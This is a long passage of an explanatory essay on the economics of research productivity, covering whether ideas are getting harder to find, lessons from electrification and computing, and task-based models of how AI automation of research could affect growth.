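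Falling ability can hardly explain the whole decline, however. If the average researcher were half as able as in the 1930s, and pay did not reflect this at all, research productivity would have fallen about 20-fold instead of 41-fold. Ability would have to have fallen 41-fold to account for the entire decline. Some chip research may have lost talent to software companies, as Guzey and his co-authors suggest, but those companies do research too, so the loss would not reduce ability in the economy as a whole.

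### Whether ideas have stopped turning into growth

All of these calculations relate research directly to growth, skipping the steps in between, where someone has an idea and someone makes money from it. An essay in the magazine Asterisk suggests that ideas may have become harder to sell rather than harder to find.

*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) separated the two steps using records of patenting by every American firm over 45 years. Patents per unit of research spending rose on average, and firms that increased their research still gained at least as many extra patents as before. An earlier version of the paper also reported little sign of a decline in high-quality patents. So the first step, from research to ideas, appears to work as well as ever.

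They then found that firms whose patents grew faster also raised output per worker faster, and that the strength of this link changed little over four decades. The decline was in the growth that patents do not account for. Suppose a typical firm once grew by 3% a year, of which 1 percentage point accompanied new patents and 2 points came from elsewhere. If it now grows by 2%, with 1 point still accompanying patents, its research did not cause the slowdown.

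This evidence is important because it covers so many firms and a step that Bloom and his co-authors skipped. But the conclusion about the first step depends on patents meaning the same thing throughout. Griliches attributed the earlier fall in patents per researcher to changes in what a patent means, and such changes could also explain a rise. If firms began to patent smaller improvements, they could obtain more patents per researcher while finding fewer ideas.

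The link between patents and growth has held steady, which partly answers that suspicion, since a flood of worthless patents should have weakened it. But invention may still be getting harder. In these results, faster growth is associated with growth in patents, so a firm that obtains the same number every year gets a shrinking benefit or none. To keep growing through invention, it must invent more each year. Patents per unit of research have risen, but unless they rise fast enough, the firm will also need ever more research, as in Jones's model, whereas in Romer's model a fixed number of researchers would be enough.

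Bloom and his co-authors also mention that established companies might have shifted towards defensive research, such as patenting variations on a product so that competitors cannot sell them. Such research can look productive in a count of patents but add nothing to what customers can buy. It is hard to measure how much research is defensive, because a company that patents twenty versions of a valve will not disclose which ones it intends to make.

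### Whether research has become less disruptive

Other researchers have tried to judge ideas by how later work cites them. In *Papers and Patents Are Becoming Less Disruptive over Time* (2023), Park, Leahey and Funk examined 45 million scientific papers and 3.9 million American patents. They called a paper disruptive if later work cites it without also citing its sources, as would happen if the paper had made them obsolete.

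The disruptiveness score of a paper or patent runs from −1 to 1. Suppose ten later papers cite a paper, its sources, or both. If six cite only the paper, two cite both, and two cite only the sources, the score is (6 − 2)/10, or 0.4. Average scores fell steeply over several decades in every broad field, but the number of highly disruptive papers and patents stayed about the same while the total grew enormously. This resembles the findings on chips, where a growing research effort produced a steady rate of progress.

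In 2024 Vincent Holst and co-authors argued in *Dataset Artefacts Are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* that the decline in measured disruptiveness came largely from bad data. If a database has no record of a paper's references, no later paper can appear to cite them, so the paper gets a disruptiveness score of 1. Missing references are more common for older papers. Suppose true scores are always zero but references are missing for 20% of early papers and 5% of recent ones. The average score would fall by 75%, from 0.2 to 0.05, even though science had not changed.

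Park, Leahey and Funk replied in 2025 that scores still decline significantly when they exclude every work without references, even with their critics' preferred data and statistical model. They added that the critics' database contains nearly three times as many papers with missing references as their own. The reply makes it unlikely that missing references produce the whole decline, but a statistically significant decline can still be much smaller than the original graphs suggested.

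Changes in citation habits also lower disruptiveness scores without any change in the science. A paper scores lower when later papers cite its sources along with it, which is more likely now that scientists list more references per paper and can find older work in seconds. For these reasons, disruptiveness is much weaker evidence than yields or drug approvals that research is getting harder.

### When more research would help

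How much more research would help depends on which of these explanations is correct. If ideas have become harder to find, more research does help, but the effort has to keep rising. In a VoxEU column, Bloom and his co-authors warned that growth in advanced economies will keep slowing unless it does. If research productivity keeps falling at its past rate, a tenfold increase in research effort would be enough to hold growth steady for about 43 years.

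If research productivity is falling because each new group of researchers is less able than the last, hiring more people is an expensive remedy. Finding talented people who never had the chance to do research would work better, as would copying a machine as good as an able researcher.

More research would be only a partial remedy if Fort and her co-authors are right. Firms that patent more still grow faster, so extra research would raise growth, but it would not fix whatever has reduced growth in firms of every kind. If the cause is weak competition, for example, governments would do more good by making it easier for new firms to enter markets than by paying for laboratories. More research could do harm where companies use it to keep competitors out, because a company with an inventing machine could quickly patent every variation on its products.

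A 41-fold fall is large enough for several of these explanations to be true together. Suppose the average researcher has become half as able and half of all research has become purely defensive. Together these would account for a fourfold fall, leaving about a tenfold fall to be explained by rising difficulty, and β would be about 1.9 instead of 3.1. If machines then increased research tenfold, their ability did not decline, and their owners wanted to sell new products, the economy would eventually be about 3.3 times as productive as it would otherwise have been, compared with 2.1 times using the published estimate of β.

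## What earlier general-purpose technologies did to the need for invention

The estimate of 3.1 for β in the whole economy covers the 1930s to the 2000s. In that time American industry completed its switch to electric power and then adopted computers. Both technologies made many other inventions possible, but research productivity still fell steeply. The estimate already includes whatever electricity and computers did to make invention easier, so another technology of the same kind would give little reason to lower it. A machine that could invent might justify lowering it if it differed from these earlier technologies in some important way.

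### Technologies that call for other inventions

Economists call electricity and computers *general-purpose technologies*. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg set out the theory in 1995. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation* (Cockburn, Henderson and Stern, 2018) lists the three usual features of such a technology: many sectors use it, it keeps improving quickly, and it leads those sectors to make their own inventions. The electric motor had all three. A motor is of little use to a baker until somebody designs a dough mixer around it, or to a dentist until somebody designs a drill.

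The further inventions also encourage people to improve the original one. A cheaper motor makes it worth designing more machines that run on motors. Those machines increase demand for motors, which makes it worth improving the motor again. Suppose each 10% improvement in motors leads other industries to invent 6% more machines, and each 10% rise in the number of machines leads motor makers to improve motors by 5%. An initial 10% improvement then brings 6% more machines, which bring a further 3% improvement in motors, and so on. Motors end up about 14% better, and there are about 9% more machines. The process dies out because each round is only 30% as large as the one before. If each round were larger than the last, the process would accelerate.

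The makers of a general-purpose technology and the industries that use it may both invest too little, because neither receives the full benefit of its work. Suppose a better motor would cost $1 million to develop and would be worth $200,000 to each of ten industries, or $2 million in total. A motor maker who could charge only 40% of that value would collect $800,000, and so would not develop it. The ten industries would then have no reason to design machines for it.

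According to this theory, a great invention increases the amount of inventing worth doing, much as Machlup had suggested in 1962, though it also makes some work pointless, such as improving the machinery it replaces. But the economic historians David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, worry that their colleagues have applied the label "general-purpose technology" to too many things, from the waterwheel to lasers and the factory system. If every important invention qualifies, the label is little help in predicting what the next one will do.

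### Why factories took decades to gain from electricity

In 1899, almost two decades after the first power stations opened, only 3% of American homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machines, according to *The Dynamo and the Computer* (David, 1990). The motors' share took about two more decades to reach half.

In a steam-powered factory, a large engine turned iron shafts along the ceilings, and belts carried the motion down to the machines. The first owners to buy electric motors mostly used them to turn sections of the same shafts, an arrangement engineers called group drive. The building, the belts and the route materials took through the factory did not change.

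The larger gains came when each machine had its own electric motor. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) argues that the energy this saved mattered less than the extra output firms got from the same labour and capital. With no overhead shafts to support, a factory could be a lightly built, single-storey building with its machines arranged in the order the work required. Materials moved through it faster, and the owner could alter one department without stopping the rest.

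David and Wright attribute the slow start largely to old factories that still worked. Suppose a steam factory costs $100 a day to run, an electric one would cost $80, and the loan for a new building of either kind costs $30 a day. Someone starting from scratch would choose electricity, at $110 a day instead of $130. But if an owner has already paid for a steam factory, replacing it would raise the daily cost from $100 to $110, so it makes sense to wait until the old factory wears out. Electricity from power companies was also expensive until the second half of the 1910s, when large regional companies under state regulation cut their prices.

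The electric share of factory power then rose rapidly, from just over 50% in 1919 to nearly 80% in 1929. Total factor productivity in American manufacturing rose by about two-thirds in the same decade, after rising by only 2% in the previous one. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 industry groups, which suggests a common cause.

David and Wright believe that electricity and changes in wages and hiring together caused the productivity surge. The First World War and then new laws had ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 industrial wages, relative to prices, were 50% to 70% higher than a decade earlier. Employers became choosier and kept their workers for longer, which suited factories where one unreliable person could hold up everyone else. David and Wright's figures for three countries show how much the gain varied.

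| Country | Yearly growth of manufacturing productivity before | During the surge | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.2% (1909–19) | 5.3% (1919–29) | just under 2% (1929–37) |
| Japan | 2.2% (1908–20) | 4.3% (1920–30) | 2.2% (1930–38) |
| Britain | 0.6% (1873–1913) | 1.9% (1924–37) | – |

By the end of the 1930s, British factories used electric power about as widely as American ones, yet their productivity had grown little more than a third as fast during the surge. *Can general purpose technology theory explain economic growth* compares electricity use in the factories of countries including Britain, the United States, France and Germany, and doesn't find the general boost to productivity that many models predict. This seriously challenges the idea that a great invention reliably brings a surge after a delay. It is weaker evidence against the explanation of why American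 factories waited, which depends on the cost of replacing buildings and not on the size of the eventual gain.

Japan's experience supports that explanation. By 1930 its factories had adopted electricity further than American ones, partly because many small workshops had never had steam engines to replace. Small match factories, for example, survived competition from two large companies by using electric motors to drive German-designed machines.

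### The shorter gain from computers

When David published his article in 1990, economists were puzzled that computers had raised productivity so little. He thought an observer in 1900 could have said the same of dynamos, the machines that generate electricity, which were "everywhere but in the productivity statistics". He compared the dynamo with the memory chip and the microprocessor, which date from around 1970. If computers followed the same timetable as electricity, their main effect on productivity was still to come.

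The computer surge came a few years later, which fits David's comparison fairly well. Gordon dates it to 1994–2004, according to *The techno pessimists same old same old*, and contrasts those ten years with about fifty years of rapid growth from the earlier inventions. He attributes the surge to an unusually steep fall in the price of computing power and an unusually large rise in spending on computers, neither of which has happened again.

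Neither technology raised the growth rate permanently. American manufacturing productivity grew much more slowly after 1929 than during the surge, and growth in the whole economy slowed similarly after 2004. In terms of the idea production function, both technologies seem to have had level effects more than growth effects.

### Inventions that produce inventions

Electric motors gave inventors more to do without much changing how they worked. Some other inventions did change how inventors worked, including a technique for breeding hybrid corn that Griliches described in 1957 as "the invention of a method of inventing".

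Breeders had previously concentrated on fertilising corn plants with their own pollen to fix desirable traits. After several generations, this produces uniform but feeble plants. Crossing two such lines gives vigorous offspring, but the feeble parents bear little seed, which made hybrid seed expensive. Double-crossing solved this by crossing two of the vigorous hybrids, which bear plenty of seed.

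No single corn hybrid suited every farm, so breeders used hybridization again and again to develop seed for different soils and climates. A method that made inventing easier therefore led to more invention. Hybridization raised yields a great deal, but breeding still got harder. Bloom and his co-authors found that research on corn seed became far less productive in the four decades after 1969, when hybrids were already long established.

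Methods of inventing differ in how many fields can use them. Cockburn and colleagues cite the Oncomouse, a genetically engineered mouse that changed biomedical research but is no help in designing aircraft. Lenses had much wider uses. Spectacles improved eyesight, but the largest effects of lenses came from microscopes and telescopes, which revealed things nobody had been able to study before. Cockburn and colleagues argue that deep learning, a kind of program that learns from large amounts of data to make predictions, could have similarly wide uses.

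| | Useful in few fields | Useful in many fields |
|---|---|---|
| Not a method of inventing | Industrial robots | Robots that sense and react, such as self-driving vehicles |
| A method of inventing | Programs that interpret brain scans | Deep learning |

The evidence in "The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation" is now dated. The paper classified 95,840 publications on artificial intelligence from 1955 to 2015 and found that work on learning programs had shifted strongly towards applications since 2009. This shows that researchers were using the method, but not that it helped them discover more. The paper's main example, the drug-discovery company Atomwise, had not yet brought a drug to market. The paper also described AI systems of the time as handling only fairly narrow problems, such as recognising faces or playing Go.

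That description is out of date. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) mentions language models that write software and others that help researchers make discoveries. The technology has also kept improving, as a general-purpose technology must. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reported in September 2026 that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year, faster than that of any other transformative technology.

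It is less clear that research in general has become more productive. Hao and colleagues found that scientists who use AI publish more papers, but not every paper contains a useful idea. Cockburn and colleagues warned that competition could also limit the benefits, because companies would race to collect training data and then refuse to share it, leaving every researcher with less to learn from.

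### What a general inventing machine would change

Electricity and hybrid corn increased the demand for inventors because only people could do the further inventing. A machine that could do every part of inventing would meet that demand itself. It could design the motor, the dough mixer and the layout of the bakery. The amount of inventing might then rise faster than after any earlier technology while the need for human inventors fell, as Good expected. The extra work that past breakthroughs created for inventors is therefore weaker evidence against his claim than it first appears.

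The machine's owner might also solve the problem of underinvestment. A company whose machines invented both the motor and the products that use it would consider the full $2 million benefit, provided it could profit from the products. If ten other companies owned such machines, the problem would remain.

The delay would be harder to remove. Electrification was slow partly because it needed further inventions, such as a better layout for the factory floor, and an inventing machine could supply those quickly. But the machine could not make existing steam factories wear out sooner; it could only make them worth replacing sooner. In the earlier example, the owner would rebuild at once if better designs cut the running cost of an electric factory from $80 a day to less than $70. Rapid invention might also lengthen the delay, because an owner who expects a much better design next year has a good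 reason to wait.

### Farming, industry and faster growth

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, thinks that a few rare innovations sped up growth in a way that electricity and computers did not. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he divides human history into eras of steady growth. The number of hunter-gatherers doubled about every 250,000 years, and the farming population later doubled about every 900 years. Since the Industrial Revolution, the world economy has come to double about every 15 years.

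Hanson argues that within each era, innovators use up the easy ideas, which slows growth, but a larger economy tries out more ideas, which speeds it up. He thinks most improvements come from people who build and use things, not from laboratories, so improvements multiply as the economy expands. Writing and computers were important, but they did not change the growth rates of their eras. He finds no technology that visibly affected the growth of world output between 1950 and 2003.

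The idea production function suggests one reason farming might have been different. If β is above zero, a technology that only makes research easier has a level effect, but a technology that lets the population multiply faster can also raise the growth rate. Hanson's case for intelligent machines is similar, since owners could produce machine workers far faster than parents and schools can produce human ones. Wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries, so replacing human labour would affect nearly everything the economy produces. He thinks even radical nanotechnology would mainly make manufacturing equipment cheaper, and such equipment accounts for less than a tenth of the American economy.

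If a third transition were as large as the previous two, growth would become 60 to 250 times faster. Hanson writes that the world economy would then double in between a week and a month. By his own numbers, doubling would be slower, taking about three weeks to three months, which is the current doubling time of 15 years divided by 250 and by 60.

Two transitions are too few to support a forecast, and the population figures for the hunting era are very rough. Hanson also concedes that nobody fully understands how or why the Industrial Revolution happened, so it is hard to know whether machines would repeat its essential feature. But his history is a good reason not to assume that growth must slow as ideas get harder to find. People had been using up easy ideas for thousands of years before the Industrial Revolution, and growth still accelerated.

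### How much of growth comes from research

In Hanson's account, machines could speed up growth largely by doing ordinary work. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue similarly in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), which challenges the assumption that the pace of invention is the main limit on prosperity. They expect AI to be worth more in ordinary jobs than in research because research has contributed only a modest part of past growth.

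Erdil and Barnett start with American labour productivity, or output per hour of work, which grew by about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022. Growth in total factor productivity accounted for about 0.8 percentage points of this. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes 0.2 points to research that private firms paid for, and Erdil and Barnett add another 0.2 points for public research, based on a study by Fieldhouse and Mertens. Together, private and public research account for about 0.4 points, a fifth of the growth in output per hour. About half of that growth came from capital deepening (more equipment and buildings per worker), and much of the rest came from sources such as better management and learning on the job.

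They then compare adding labour with adding research. If all labour in the American economy increased by 1%, output would rise by about 0.6%. They think a 1% increase in research would add only about a fifth as much. Even if research produced all growth in total factor productivity, as Bloom and his co-authors assume, that 1% increase would add about 0.3%. In that case, ten times as much research would eventually double output, while ten times as much labour would quadruple it.

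This comparison is weaker than it looks, because increasing all labour tenfold requires far more machines than increasing research labour tenfold. Erdil and Barnett say the United States spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. A 1% increase in research labour therefore costs a twentieth as much as a 1% increase in all labour, but adds a fifth to a half as much output. Each extra dollar spent on research labour would eventually add four to ten times as much output as a dollar spent on labour in general, or half that if equipment accounts for half of what research achieves. While machines are scarce, society might gain most by using them for research.

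The owners of AI systems might still prefer to use them for ordinary work rather than research. Most of the benefit of research goes to people other than those who pay for it, and it often arrives years later, whereas a machine that keeps a company's accounts earns money immediately. So Erdil and Barnett may well be right about how companies will use AI, even if everyone else would benefit more from research.

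Their calculation also attributes to capital some growth that research caused. When better designs raise output, people invest part of the increase in new equipment, and economists count the result as capital deepening. In the standard theory of growth, if the output elasticity of labour is 0.6, each percentage point of growth in total factor productivity eventually supports about 1.7 points of growth in output per hour. Research then contributes about 0.7 points instead of 0.4, or 35% of the total instead of about 20%.

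The growth accounting by Jones and Tonetti supports the emphasis on automation, although invention plays a larger part in it. They estimate that if the United States had automated no more tasks after 1950, it would have lost essentially all its growth in total factor productivity up to 2023. In their model, a firm gives a task to a machine when the machine becomes as cheap as the worker, so the switch itself saves nothing. The savings come afterwards, because machines improve faster than people, by at least 3 percentage points a year according to the March 2026 version of their paper. If a worker and a machine both cost $10 for a task on the day of the switch, and only the machine then gets cheaper, by 3% a year, the firm saves about $2.60 per task after ten years. Those savings depend on somebody inventing better machines. The estimates are preliminary, partly because they asked ChatGPT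 what share of tasks each sector had automated.

Erdil and Barnett also doubt that AI will take over research before other jobs. They looked at 14 tasks that medical scientists do and judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for six, including only one of the five most important. The other eight involve work such as preparing tissue samples and directing studies. They argue that a system that could do all 14 tasks could already do most ordinary jobs.

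*Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that companies have strong reasons to automate AI research early. The research needs little manual work, salaries are very high, regulators mostly leave it alone, and researchers can try many bad ideas to find one good one. The reply also argues that governments may care more about research on chips and weapons than its share of economic growth would suggest. These are good reasons to expect AI research to be an exception, but they have little bearing on medicine or materials, where experiments take up much more of the work.

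Commenting on *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* on the forum LessWrong, a reader objected that past growth understates what research could contribute, because scientists can keep only a few things in mind at once and take decades to train, and too few people can put their discoveries to use. A co-author replied that the argument concerned formal research, not technological progress as a whole, which also depends on infrastructure, tools and ordinary labour. This reply makes the thesis easier to defend but narrower. Machines that built laboratories, ran factories and trained users would speed up technological progress even if nobody counted their work as research.

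Measured output also doesn't include everything people gain from an invention. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum observed that a cure for cancer would be worth much more to humanity than its economic value. If most of the patients it saved had already retired, the cure might add very little to output per hour.

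## When machines take over only part of research

If a machine could only reason, people would still have to do eight of the 14 tasks, such as preparing tissue samples, on Erdil and Barnett's list for medical scientists. How much the machine would speed up medical research depends on how well improved reasoning can make up for a shortage of samples, and economists have a model for working this out.

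### Research as a set of tasks

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, treat AI as the latest stage of the automation that began with spinning machines and steam engines. They divide work into many tasks. People do all of them at first, and then machines take over one after another. The paper applies this first to producing goods and then to research, where the tasks include finding data, ordering supplies, solving equations and running experiments.

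The outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which economists write as σ (sigma). If σ is below one, every task is essential. A laboratory with unlimited data analysis but no experiments makes no progress, and with only a few experiments its progress is still limited. Economists call an essential task that improves slowly a *weak link*, because it limits overall progress however much the other tasks improve.

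Aghion and colleagues think σ is below one in research, partly because the alternative is hard to believe. If σ were above one, a growing stock of laboratory equipment could make up for a lack of researchers, and their model would produce explosive growth without any AI.

The idea of weak links comes partly from the economist William Baumol, who observed in 1967 that industries with fast productivity growth often shrink as a share of the economy. Farming is the usual example. Farmers learned to grow far more food, but people did not want to eat ten times as much, so food became cheap and most of the money and workers went elsewhere. Growth then depended increasingly on industries that are hard to improve. The same could happen in a laboratory, with the pace of research depending more on everything else as the machines' tasks become cheaper.

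### The most that free machine work could add

Suppose a laboratory has 100 researchers split evenly across ten equally important tasks. Machines then take over nine of the tasks and do unlimited amounts of them for free. All 100 researchers move to the tenth task, so the laboratory gets ten times as much of it done. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is close to zero, the tasks combine in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and wheels, and research effort rises tenfold.

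If σ is higher, abundant output on the other nine tasks can partly make up for the shortage of the tenth. Unlimited data analysis, for instance, might allow researchers to learn more from each experiment. When σ is 0.5, research effort is the harmonic mean of the tasks' outputs, which is the number of tasks divided by the sum of one over each output. At the start every task has an output of 10, so the mean is 10. Afterwards the nine automated tasks add nothing to the sum, and the tenth has an output of 100. The mean is then 10 ÷ (1/100), or 1,000, so research effort has risen a hundredfold.

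For other values of σ, research effort is

R = [average of x^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

where x is the output of each task, in units that make R equal to the number of researchers, L, when people do everything. Let f be the share of tasks that machines perform. When σ is below one, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative, so a task with unlimited output adds zero to the average. Each of the remaining tasks has an output of L/(1−f), because the same researchers now cover fewer tasks. Putting these into the equation gives

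R = [(1−f) × (L/(1−f))^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)) = L(1−f)^(−1/(1−σ)).

This 100-fold rise is a ceiling, because real machines are neither free nor unlimited. If the machines in the example did only 100 times as much of the nine tasks as people used to, research effort would rise about 53-fold.

The table shows the ceiling as a multiple of L. The last column gives the eventual gain in productivity when machines do 90% of tasks, with β = 3.1 and λ = 1.

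| σ | Half of tasks automated | 90% automated | 99% automated | Eventual productivity gain at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 2 | 10 | 100 | 2.1 times |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 27 | 720 | 2.9 times |
| 0.5 | 4 | 100 | 10,000 | 4.4 times |
| 0.61 | 5.9 | 366 | 134,000 | 6.7 times |

With 90% of tasks automated, the ceiling on research effort is about 37 times as high when σ is 0.61 as when it is near zero, but the eventual gain in productivity is only about three times as large, because research gets harder quickly when β is 3.1. In a field where β was 0.2, the same difference in σ would change the eventual gain by a factor of more than 60 million.

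The last few tasks matter as much as all the earlier ones. When σ is 0.5, automating the first 90% of tasks multiplies research effort by 100, and automating the next 9% multiplies it by 100 again. A machine that did only the six reasoning tasks among the 14 in medical research would speed it up about threefold at most, if all 14 were equally important.

When β is above zero, a single round of automation raises the level of productivity but not its long-run growth rate. Steady automation can sustain growth. If machines took over 2% of the remaining tasks every year and σ were 0.5, a fixed number of researchers would produce 4% more research effort each year. With β at 3.1, that would support productivity growth of about 1.3% a year without population growth, which would remove the limit that worried Charles Jones. Automation could continue at this pace for a long time, since after a century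 people would still be doing about 13% of the tasks they do now.

Aghion and colleagues also describe how partial automation might backfire. Much like Bazzichi and colleagues, they argue that faster invention makes each new product obsolete sooner. If every invention needs a machine step and then a human step, companies earn less from the human step as the machines get faster. In the extreme case, companies stop paying for that step and growth ends.

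### How well one research task can replace another

The best direct evidence on σ in research comes from Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*. In earlier work with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, he estimated how different people's contributions combine in hundreds of scientific and technological fields. The results suggest that σ is below one in all of them and about 0.5 in the typical field, so a brilliant colleague only partly makes up for a weak one. But because these estimates come from differences between people, they may not be a good guide to whether fast computing makes up for slow laboratory work.

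Benjamin Jones also argues from his experience with large statistical studies, where his computer takes a minute to do a calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand. Yet economists have not come to understand the economy millions of times faster. Charles Jones (2026) makes a similar point in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* and adds that people still have to decide which calculation to do and which hypothesis to test.

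These examples make it hard to believe that σ is one or more, since a single unlimited task would then be enough for unlimited research. They are much weaker evidence of its exact value. If calculation had been 5% of the cost of research, making it free would have sped research up by 11% with σ at 0.5 and by 67% with σ at 0.9. Spread over decades of gradual improvement, either speedup could easily go unnoticed.

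Jones and Tonetti use a σ of 0.3 for the economy as a whole. They cite an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour of 0.3 from a review of many studies, and more recent estimates of 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. They treat these as upper limits on σ because firms can also replace workers by giving whole tasks to machines, which makes capital and labour look easier to substitute for each other than the tasks themselves are. If research resembles the rest of the economy, the bottom row of the table is optimistic.

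Computers are another sign that σ is below one. The share of American business income that goes to owners of computing equipment rose to about 4.3% around 2000 and has since fallen to 3.0%, even though the amount of computing has grown enormously. The price of computing fell faster than firms found uses for it, much as happened with food.

### Why infinite software would add only 2%

The same model produces two results that are hard to reconcile: a hundredfold increase in research, and an example Charles Jones often uses in which unlimited free software would make the United States only about 2% richer.

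In the software example, Jones and Tonetti calculate that output rises by a factor of

(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

where s is the share of total spending that goes to the tasks in question. Software accounts for about 2% of the American economy, so with σ at 0.5 the gain is 2%. At their preferred σ of 0.3, it is less than 1%.

The exponent is smaller than the one in the ceiling formula because Jones and Tonetti keep everything else fixed, so the programmers whose work has become unnecessary do not move to other jobs. If they did, the gain would be about 4% instead of 2%. It would still be small because there are few programmers to move and software is a small part of what people buy. The next table gives the gains for different shares of spending when σ is 0.5.

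| Share of spending that becomes free | Freed workers do nothing else | Freed workers move to other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 2% | 4% |
| One third | 50% | 125% |
| 90% | 10-fold | 100-fold |

The middle row shows another of Jones and Tonetti's examples, in which machines do half of all human work, roughly the part that someone could do remotely at a computer. With a σ of 0.3, they find that output rises by less than a fifth. If the freed workers moved to the remaining jobs and did them as well as the people already there, output would rise by nearly 80%. That second figure is too high, because many accountants would make poor electricians, but assuming that all the freed workers would stay idle is too pessimistic.

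The 2% figure also measures only the value of having more of what software already does. If software were free and unlimited, firms would use it for tasks that people do now, and its share of the work would no longer be 2%. The example is a good argument against expecting large gains from faster programming alone, but it doesn't rule out large gains from AI.

### What a research budget would buy

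Benjamin Jones applies the task model to a laboratory with a fixed budget that it can spend on people or machines. In the United States and other rich countries, about two-thirds of research spending goes on people and the rest on machines, buildings and materials. Jones calculates how much faster research would go in several cases, mostly with σ at 0.5.

| What changes | Increase in the pace of research |
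|---|---|
| AI does half of the existing non-human tasks, with unlimited productivity | 1.44 times |
| All existing non-human tasks become unlimited | 2.25 times |
| Machines take over every human task but are no better than today's machines | 2.25 times |
| Unlimited machines also take over 25% of human tasks | 4 times |
| Unlimited machines also take over 90% of human tasks | 225 times |

The 225 is higher than the 100 in the ceiling formula because the third of the budget already spent on machines becomes free as well. People would then do tasks that used to take up a fifteenth of the budget, and 15 squared is 225. The third row assumes that machines do half of all research tasks today, which is a guess.

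He finds that, with σ at 0.5, research cannot speed up tenfold until machines do about half of what human researchers do now, however productive the machines are. Once they do 80%, they need to be only about ten times as productive as they are today. He applies this to a prediction by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, of "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". If more than half of the tasks that human researchers do in a field cannot be done inside a computer, even millions of such geniuses would not speed it up tenfold. They might speed up pure mathematics or software design that much, because nearly all of the work there is thinking, but not particle physics.

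Weak links would then limit growth a second time, because people need many different things. Suppose two equally important industries have a σ of 0.5 between them, and research makes one ten times as productive while the other stays the same. Total output becomes only about 1.8 times as high if workers stay where they are, and about 2.3 times as high if they can move. An inventing machine that was excellent at designing software but poor at improving elderly care would therefore add less to growth than hoped, even if nothing held back its software research.

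Even a modest acceleration would eventually make people much richer, though they would go on inventing. Benjamin Jones calculates that if AI raised productivity growth from 1.8% to 2.6% a year, living standards in 150 years would be about 50 times as high as today, rather than about 15 times.

The share of tasks that machines can do in each field is measurable in principle. Benjamin Jones suggests using tests such as PaperBench, which divides the work of replicating 20 machine-learning papers into 8,316 tasks. The best AI system in the 2025 study completed 21% of them. That figure is out of date because AI has improved so much since then, but the method is promising. It would be harder to use in biology, where somebody would have to pay for the experiments.

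Progress has also been uneven across the stages of research. In *AI in Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) distinguish strong aids to design, such as AlphaFold for proteins, from tools for generating questions, whose benefits are subtler. They expect AI to help more in biology, which has plenty of data, than in physics, where observations that contradict existing theory are scarce. If choosing questions is an essential task, it could remain a weak link long after machines have taken over the rest.

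Machines might instead take over the easier discoveries in every stage, not whole stages. Cunningham and Shetty (2026) model AI that can find ideas only up to a certain difficulty. More of these machines would find those ideas sooner, but people would still have to find the harder ones. Progress would then depend on how quickly the machines became able to find harder ideas, and adding more copies of the same machine would eventually achieve nothing.

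### Automation and growth since 1950

Machines have been taking over tasks for a long time, so history can be used to test how much weak links matter. Jones and Tonetti do this by estimating what the United States would have lost without new automation after 1950.

Jones and Tonetti start with official statistics, in which labour productivity in private business, adjusted for labour's share of income, grew by 2.3% a year between 1950 and 2023. Part of that growth came from people concentrating on fewer tasks as machines took over the others. To find out how much, Jones and Tonetti needed to know how fast automation had happened, which no statistical office records. They considered hiring assistants to search the literature, but used ChatGPT's research tool instead. It listed at least 100 essential tasks for each sector, all of which people could in principle do, and estimated how far machines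 had taken over each task in each decade.

According to these estimates, machines did 33% of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, taking over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. With σ at 0.3, concentrating people on fewer tasks would raise labour productivity by 1.7 ÷ 0.7, or about 2.4% a year. Actual growth was slightly lower, at 2.3%, so this effect would account for all of it, with no contribution from people getting better at individual tasks or from any other source. Jones and Tonetti conclude that growth came from machines, which improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did.

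They then calculate what would have happened if the same machines had been confined to the one-third of tasks they did in 1950. Those tasks would have become so cheap that the share of income going to machines and other capital would have fallen almost to zero, instead of being 42%. Further improvements to the machines would have made hardly any difference, and 87% of productivity growth would have been lost. If this is right, improving machines at tasks they already do cannot sustain growth for long.

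The result is sensitive to both σ and ChatGPT's estimates. With σ at 0.1, the loss is at least 57%, and with σ at 0.5 it is 134%, so productivity would have fallen. If automation was only half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, with machines doing about 64% of tasks in 2023 instead of 81%, the data no longer show that machines improved much faster than people in private business, and automation may have contributed very little. A chatbot or a team of assistants could easily make an error of that size.

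The estimate of automation's share of past growth has also changed. A February 2026 summary of the authors' talk for Markus' Academy, *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), put it at around half, while the March version of the paper puts it at 87%.

### Two simulations of the future

Jones and Tonetti use the same model to simulate the coming decades. In it, new ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the larger economy pays for more research. Research gets harder roughly as fast as Bloom and his co-authors estimated. The simulations start in 2020 and differ mainly in how fast machines improve.

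In one scenario, machines keep improving at the pace of private business since 1950. Growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and in 2060 people are just 13% richer than if growth had stayed at 2%. Whether people must always do some of the tasks makes no visible difference for about 75 years.

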